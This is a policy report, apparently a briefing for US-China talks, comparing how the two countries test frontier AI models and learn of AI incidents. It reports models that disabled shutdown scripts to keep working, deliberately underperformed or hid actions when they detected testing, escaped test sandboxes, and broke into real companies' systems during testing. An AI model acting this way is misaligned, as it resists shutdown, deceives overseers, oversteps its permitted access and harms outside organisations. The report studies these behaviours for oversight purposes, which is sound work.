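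The report also shows that the testers' access depends on who made the model. CAISI downloaded the two Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, sending no questions to either company's service. For the American models it used the companies' services, and for the capability tests it had versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after its release. It can start testing American models earlier and examine them in more depth, as long as the companies agree.

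To judge how far behind a Chinese model is, CAISI combines many tests into one scale and looks for an American model at the same level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model, tested in April, about eight months behind the frontier. Two models from different companies are too few to show that the gap is closing. But these estimates help American officials judge how long they have before a danger seen in an American model appears in a Chinese one that anybody can download.

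CAISI's safeguard tests are closer to the Dialogue's subject. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten practical tasks in building software attacks that CAISI gave it without malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI adds that these results are a lower bound on the danger, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its tendency to refuse.

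The biology test is seriously limited because it measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A confident, detailed but wrong recipe would score as badly as a correct one. It is harder to measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, which testers call uplift. On 24 November NIST published draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027, so American negotiators who want to discuss an uplift threshold with China this winter will have to work from the draft.

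CAISI has experience testing models with another government. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. The American technical group could learn from how the two institutes divided the work, though Britain is an ally and neither institute was testing a model from its own country.

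### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

CAISI does all this on a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small for the job. If CAISI spent all $10 million on staff, at $250,000 each including benefits and overheads, it could employ only 40 people, with nothing left for computers.

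Few people in Washington defend the figure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for more funding, protection from political turnover and a rapid expansion of secure government computing. AI companies may also favour more funding, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

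CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its funding. Collin Burns became head in April 2026, but the White House pushed him out four days later because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman still held both jobs in early November.

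Burns's removal is the more worrying of the two departures. The people who know most about testing frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. If the government rules out candidates because they worked at a company it disfavors, it has few experts left to choose from.

In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked about the pause in a 26 June letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but not to Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

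The pause on Chinese models was short. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST released the findings nine days later as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Later entries in NIST's publication list for the centre include the joint test with Britain, an assessment of the later GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and the November draft on uplift. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

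But CAISI now publishes on a narrower range of subjects. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI's reports on Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, which the president's AI Action Plan had directed it to study. The GLM-5.2 report covers neither. Every evaluation on the list since June is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The pause may not be the cause, because the only pre-release test on the list dates from the Biden years, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Chinese officials can therefore read plenty about CAISI's view of Chinese safeguards, but very little about how it judges American models before release.

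CAISI may also come under closer White House supervision. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

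This could narrow the gap between expertise and authority, since testers who work down the corridor from Kratsios can warn him within minutes. Supporters also hope it will bring more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry. The critics' concern matters more for talks with China, where the testers are useful mainly because the other side can believe them. A Chinese engineer would have reason to doubt a clean result for an American model if it came from an office that answers to the president's advisers.

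CAISI's mandate does not help build trust with China either. It includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Asia Society's analysts call CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion of testing but awkward as a formal counterpart, because it also produces politically charged assessments of Chinese companies. They add that its officials have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

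### Nuclear tests in secret

CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified tests, and some dangers can't be tested that way. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, deals with one of them. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for whether they could help someone acquire a nuclear or radiological weapon. Before the September summit, Asia Society described the department and the NNSA as the only parts of the government that had run classified tests of frontier models on an ongoing basis.

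The tests bring together Anthropic's engineers and weapons scientists because neither group could do the job alone. The engineers can tell how their model behaves, but they do not know which of its answers would save a bomb-maker a year of work. The weapons scientists do know, but the law forbids them to write it down in a public test.

The NNSA and Anthropic also developed a classifier, a program that sorts requests to a model about nuclear matters so that the company can block dangerous ones and allow others, such as a student's question about reactors. In principle, a classifier lets a company use the weapons scientists' judgment every day without holding the secrets behind it. Anthropic is sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

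The NNSA's testing is the most complete in the American government because it identified a danger and led to a working safeguard. But it is narrow, as Asia Society names only one company whose models have gone through it. It is also voluntary, so if the NNSA found that a new model could reveal too much, it would have to persuade the company to fix the model.

Asia Society's analysts think nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be the easiest subject for starting technical exchanges with China, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. They are probably right about the shared interest, but the exchange itself would be harder because American testers are not allowed to reveal what they know best. The testers could still explain how to build a classifier and count its mistakes.

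### The June 2026 order, step by step

The NSA's role in testing comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after the White House shelved a version in May. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order rule out such a system.

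The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. They had to consult Cairncross, Kratsios and, through NIST's director, the commerce secretary. The lobbying firm BGR compared the order's two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the White House had added even this consulting role for the commerce secretary only after May.

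The Treasury's place at the head of the list matters for the Dialogue because it gives Bessent shared formal responsibility for the government's main system for testing models' hacking skills. The order also put his department in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The system begins with a benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. It is classified to protect American hacking methods. The three bodies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

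The NSA's director then decides which models are covered. The order requires him to consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Commerce, which houses CAISI, is not on this second list. CAISI can therefore influence how the test works, but the order doesn't require the NSA to ask CAISI's testers about a particular model.

Every step is voluntary for developers. A company may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

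The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer only a week. But the period ends when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If a company gave the government's testers the full 30 days and then gave its partners a month, the testers would have two months before general release. Early access also lets partners such as banks and power companies use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems before criminals have the same tool.

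If the NSA discovers in those weeks that a model can shut down a regional power grid, it can tell the company, protect government networks and help to choose which utilities get the model first. The order gives it no power to delay the release, and states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or approval. The government can use export controls to restrict foreign access to a model, but neither the NSA nor CAISI holds that power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models this way, and Anthropic withdrew the public one altogether until the restriction was lifted, according to Brookings.

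The testing system was ready at the start of August, roughly on schedule. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official who announced this did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) found that the administration had still not published the framework.

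Some of that secrecy is hard to defend. Classifying a benchmark protects real secrets, but an attacker would learn very little from the rules for handing over a model, the deadlines or the number of models tested. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are taking part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the order, complains that Americans have to take AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

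The NSA's central role also creates a difficulty with China. The agency breaks into foreign networks, so a model that is good at hacking is a possible tool for it as well as a danger. Asia Society's analysts warn that close cooperation between the government and leading AI companies can strengthen Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the American security state. Giving an intelligence service access to a model before anyone else will make that belief easier for Chinese officials to hold.

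The order is also limited to hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen, or one that resisted its operators' control, would not become a covered frontier model on those grounds. CAISI can test for the pathogen risk under its agreements with companies, but it must do so on a small budget and without classified information about biological weapons.

### Outside auditors and three bills

In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for what he called "tremendous self-policing". The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the commitments.

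Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. The White House announced both deadlines on 3 December.

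Auditors would add skilled people, whom the government lacks, and would cover Meta and Nvidia, which are not on Asia Society's list of companies with CAISI agreements. But using auditors would not improve the government's own ability to test models. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, and an audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, not what its model can do. American officials could use the findings in talks with China only if they received the auditors' reports and had permission to share some of the contents.

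Congress could supply the missing power to act. Three proposals were pending there in early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. That would put legal authority in the same department as the testers for the first time.

| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
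|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

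Schiff's bill would do the most to change a negotiation with Beijing. Companies would need approval before releasing a model, so American officials could promise that no model above an agreed threshold would go on sale untested. At present they can only ask companies to arrange testing. The government would learn more about the models under the SAFE AI draft, because evaluators working inside a company could see a model during training without waiting for an invitation. Trahan's bill would let officials block a model, but without binding standards they would have to argue each case separately, and a Chinese negotiator could not know in advance what they would block.

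Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in June he signed an order stating that it does not impose compulsory licensing. A new regulator would also have to recruit from the same small pool of testers as CAISI. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, American negotiators would depend on the testers they have now until the second half of 2028.

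## Chinese bodies that can test frontier models

China already has something like the approval rule that Schiff wants for the United States. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must test the service and register it with the CAC. The CAC can therefore keep a model off the market, which neither CAISI nor the NSA can do. But the CAC built the system mainly to control what chatbots write about politics.

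### How a model gets clearance

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to evaluate the safety of their own services, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest explain in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025).

The company can work from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The draft covered the training data, the model itself and the security measures around the service. According to Geopolitechs, the standards committee explained that companies could follow it in their own evaluations and that regulators could refer to it. A note to Georgetown University's English translation questions whether Beijing can enforce the stricter parts, such as requiring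 explicit permission to train on copyrighted works, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

The company then files the service with the CAC. Asia Society's analysts call this filing the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI in China. They say the CAC requires a security assessment from developers of the large language models that other services run on. The CAC works with technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. Once the CAC has cleared the service, the company can launch it.

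If a Beijing company wants to launch an assistant that writes software, its staff check the training data, test the assistant with awkward questions, including political ones, and send the results to the CAC. Officials can learn from these results whether the assistant avoids forbidden answers about party history, but they may learn nothing about whether it can hack into a bank's computers.

The CAC's interests have widened since it built its mandatory testing system. Sheehan says its newer concerns include psychological harm, the practical risks of AI agents, and cyberattacks. Because the testing system already exists, the CAC could add a hacking test more easily than Washington could create a licensing system.

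China would need better testers first. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology support centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said the country urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Li is probably describing the intended system, since Wang's remarks suggest that regular professional testing is not yet in place.

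Few Chinese safety test results are public, so an American official preparing for the Dialogue has little to read. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and the company had published the result by launch day for just nine, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more in private, and the CAC's files presumably hold some of those results. Without a similar count for American companies, the figure can't show that Chinese companies test less than American ones.

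The filing system also has a gap that matters for the incident channel. The draft standard applied to services that people reach through a chat window or programming interface, so a model that a company is still training or testing in-house could escape onto the internet before anyone had to file anything. OpenAI's model was at that stage when it entered the Australian health-statistics service in June.

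### The standards committee, CNCERT and CAICT

The CAC leaves most of the technical detail to TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 drafts its documents with the organisations they will affect. Contributors to its January 2026 draft guide to using AI safely included CNCERT and the CAC's support centre, as well as two of the big state banks, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and Xiaomi. The committee can therefore draw on people who know how companies build and run AI systems, while companies help write the standards that regulators may later apply to them.

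TC260 recently set up WG9, a working group on AI safety and security that leads much of the work on new AI standards. Sheehan expects it to become one of the main places where the Chinese state decides how to handle frontier risks. WG9 may be a more useful contact for American testers than the CAC's leadership, because the group's members decide what a test has to measure.

CNCERT coordinates cybersecurity work and helped publish version 2.0 of TC260's AI safety framework. Its staff know what real attacks on Chinese networks look like, which should help anyone designing a test of a model's hacking ability.

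The industry ministry has its own testers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which sets industry standards and tests and certifies products. CAICT also hosts an industry alliance through which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. These closely followed the promises AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary written after Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, reports that DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the commitments there. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was uneven too.

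CAICT can therefore convene companies, but their commitments are voluntary and it cannot enforce them. The CAC has more power over companies but, according to Wang, too little testing. Expertise and authority are split between these two bodies in China, much as they are between CAISI and the security agencies in the United States.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

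| Version | What it added | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Risks inside AI systems and risks from their use | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Wider effects on jobs and ethics; principles for grading risks | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Separate treatment of AI agents and of robots | Models have already deceived testers and broken out of test environments |

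Version 2.0 sorts risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as models that invent facts or poisoned training data. Application risks come from how people use it, such as for help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Derivative risks are the knock-on effects on society, from lost jobs to AI that escapes human control.

TC260 revised the framework because AI breakthroughs had been "beyond expectation", Jiang reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). The new passage on a leap in intelligence fits that explanation. In the 2024 version, the drafters could not rule out loss of control. A year later, they described how it might begin and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of the framework. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival,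 according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies grading as the other big change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a rubric that each sector's regulator should adapt to its own field, so health and transport regulators could end up with different scales. The 2026 version bases the grade on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

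These criteria suit ordinary products. An AI that reads X-rays in every Chinese hospital deserves more attention than one that recommends films in a single city. The criteria work less well for a frontier model that could design a pathogen but that only a few engineers have used, because it would score low on scale and perhaps on setting. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, considers only a model's hacking abilities. Officials who compare the two countries' grades will have to remember that a high grade in China may reflect how many people use a model as well as how dangerous its abilities are.

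TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further on loss of control, and much of what it adds concerns incidents that have already happened. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its progress will outrun their ability to predict and control it.

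Because the filing system relies on companies' own tests, an honest company could report to the CAC that a dangerous model had passed, when the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. American and British testers face the same problem, and neither side would have to hand over a model to discuss it, so it is a promising topic for a technical working group.

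Other parts of the document would be harder to discuss. It lists foreign export controls among the security risks to AI, because a country might cut off China's supply of chips and software. No American delegation could accept the whole list as a shared set of categories.

None of the framework's three versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has become more cautious about issuing binding rules since it regulated generative AI, and that it uses TC260's annual update to keep its influence. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against. A company that files its models with the CAC every few months has good reason to care what is in the framework, even if the law doesn't require it to comply.

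### From the framework to usable tests

Sheehan reports that the risk list in version 2.0 has become the plan for batches of new technical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a practice guide for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, which TC260 issued a week after publishing version 2.0. TC260's January 2026 draft deals more with organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, than with the companies that train frontier models.

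Agents have since become the main subject. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines asking developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user. A major standards body also published a 90-page report on agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The proposed standards are still some way from being usable tests, and they don't set a score that a company's agent has to reach.

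In July, one of the industry ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark, because existing frameworks could not meet the need. Chen reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will include jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick models out of their safeguards. None of the six criteria obviously covers whether a model can find a flaw in a power company's software or help someone make a virus more contagious. As announced, the benchmark looks more like a quality check for commercial chatbots than a counterpart to CAISI's hacking tests.

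### The laboratories with evaluation skill

Most Chinese researchers who test for such dangers work outside the ministries. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute led by Zhou Bowen, has the most developed public programme. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. They also released an analysis, based on this process, of Chinese and foreign models.

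AI Frontiers considers this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to models that deceive people or help to spread weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks the laboratory studied and its methods had moved closer to those in the United States and Britain. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Shared software helps the Dialogue, because if two teams get different scores on the same task, they can compare their settings line by line to find out why, without first arguing about whose test is better.

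The commentary still describes Chinese work on evaluation as far less mature than American and British work. Singer and colleagues report that Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) have all done substantial testing, ranging from whether a model produces output that Beijing considers harmful to China's image to whether it will advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. But they caution that it is sometimes unclear exactly what the testers did and how well.

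BAAI is a research institute that also brings together much of Beijing's AI community. At its conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a national AI safety institute. BAAI would be an awkward partner for American officials because it is on a US trade blacklist.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance dates from February 2025. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The institute works as a kind of safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to evaluate Chinese models. Asia Society's analysts will treat Zeng's inclusion in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how the Chinese government intends to approach the talks.

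Concordia AI, which is separate from all three, has published results most regularly. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so some of that rise may come from changes in the tests. Even so, three months before the November round was due, a Chinese organisation was telling Chinese readers that frontier models were becoming more dangerous.

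Foreign testers have produced some of the most concrete findings about Chinese models, such as CAISI's on GLM-5.2. Britain's institute also found that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which it was being tested. If no Chinese tester had seen this first, Chinese officials learned about it from Britain.

The Chinese laboratories also lack some of what CAISI and the Energy Department have. Asia Society's analysts see no sign that the laboratories have built close ties with China's cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, or with the police ministry's operational channels, that would let them test models in controlled or classified conditions. Their testers also don't seem to work as closely with AI companies as CAISI's do. Without such ties, a laboratory can test whether a model will answer a question about a pathogen, but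 it may have nobody with the clearance to say whether the answer would work.

### Whether CnAISDA is China's AI safety institute

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) abroad as its counterpart to bodies like CAISI. The idea of having such a body gained momentum in 2024, as the Biden administration prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes that November. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety began to press the government to create one.

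Would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent China. Parts of the bureaucracy also competed to control the new body. The government eventually chose a coalition of existing organisations, and CnAISDA debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three months too late for the American meeting.

Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They also include the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that provides services to industry associations and has little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, were surprised by its inclusion. They suggest that it may handle administration or represent the interests of AI development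 in a group with many safety specialists.

CnAISDA's relationship to the government is unclear, perhaps deliberately. It is not formally part of the state, but Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that it has government backing. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

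CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. It can therefore fairly be called China's AI safety institute if that means a body that represents the country at international meetings, but not if it means one that examines models. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, but someone else would have to test whether a model had crossed them.

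There are still good reasons for the network. A new agency would have needed years to hire people who already work at Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. The government would also have had to choose one institution over its rivals, which might then have stopped cooperating. Canada, France and India have built networks too. CnAISDA also gives a platform to people Chinese leaders already know. Xi wrote a public letter praising Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think the group may already have influenced Xi's thinking on AI risk.

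Asia Society's analysts worry that CnAISDA, a network of institutions, may have trouble working with CAISI, a single agency. CAISI's director can assign staff to a joint test and set a deadline. CnAISDA would have to ask a member for staff, and that member might have its own priorities or belong to a different ministry. If Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT disagreed about a result, it is unclear who in the network could decide for China. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to get a seat at international meetings, which would give it little reason to pay for testing.

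The network's looseness does little harm to exchanges of methods and may even help, since university researchers can discuss a half-finished test more freely than officials can. But it is poorly suited to anything urgent. An American official with a question about a runaway Chinese model needs a duty officer who can be reached at any hour, and CnAISDA had no employees of its own in 2025.

### Whether Beijing is building a national tester

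The party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024. Many foreign observers expected an institute that would test frontier models at home, but China set up CnAISDA instead. In mid-2026 Asia Society's analysts wrote that Beijing still had no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk, and it does not appear to have announced one by early December.

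Pressure for such a body has grown, some of it from the security services. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. If his ministry led testing of frontier models, China would gain a tester with authority and access to secrets, but it would also be a spy agency, so American officials would have the same problem with it that Beijing has with the NSA.

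Asia Society's analysts hope instead that the Dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them real power. The CAC could do much of this without a new agency. It could add hacking and biological tests to its filing requirements for the most capable models, and name Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to run them. The CAC could then hold back a release based on the chosen laboratory's results, and CAISI would know which laboratory to contact.

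## Finding out about incidents at home

CAISI and a designated Chinese laboratory could help each other in an emergency only if someone told them about it. Someone at the company running the model, or at an organisation whose systems the model has entered, first has to recognise that the event is serious and persuade a manager to report it. The report then has to reach an official who can assess it, and that official has to contact whoever runs the incident channel.

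Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, MIT researcher Thompson said in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a talk at a 2026 NIST workshop. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by the non-profit The Future Society of its December 2025 meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, concludes that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

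Incidents are hard to find out about partly because the victim and the developer each see only part of what happened. A hospital whose records system has been broken into knows about the damage, but it may not know that an AI model did it, or whose model it was. The developer can see in its logs what the model did, but may never learn what happened afterwards. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". They point out that developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs, and that they have the least reason to report them.

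### Break-ins during testing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies acknowledged that models they were testing had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

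CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar events at two other developers.

| Company | When the public heard | What it heard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September | Four break-ins by Claude models |
| Meta | August | A model under test had entered another company's systems |
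| Google | September | A Gemini model had entered three companies' systems |

Anthropic's disclosures alone were spread over 41 days. These dates do not show how long each company had known about the incidents, or whether it told a government before the public. Both facts matter more to the incident channel than the date of the press coverage.

British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude. When officials run a test themselves, they can see a problem as soon as the company does, without anyone having to decide whether to notify them.

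### Who has to report in the United States

A government could learn of an AI incident through three sets of American rules. California and New York have passed laws aimed at developers of frontier models, and the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is aimed at victims of cyberattacks.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
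|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| CIRCIA | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No final rule in force; the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November |

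Both state laws add a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 is the only one of the three that already binds AI companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

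- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
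- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The report can be short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. That last item is useful because the law covers models not yet on sale, which China's filing system for AI services may not cover.

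The 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report, and it or the state's attorney general may send it to the federal government. The law sets no deadline for forwarding the report and requires them to consider risks to trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity and national security first. Federal officials could therefore learn of a serious incident more than 15 days after the company discovers it, or not at all.

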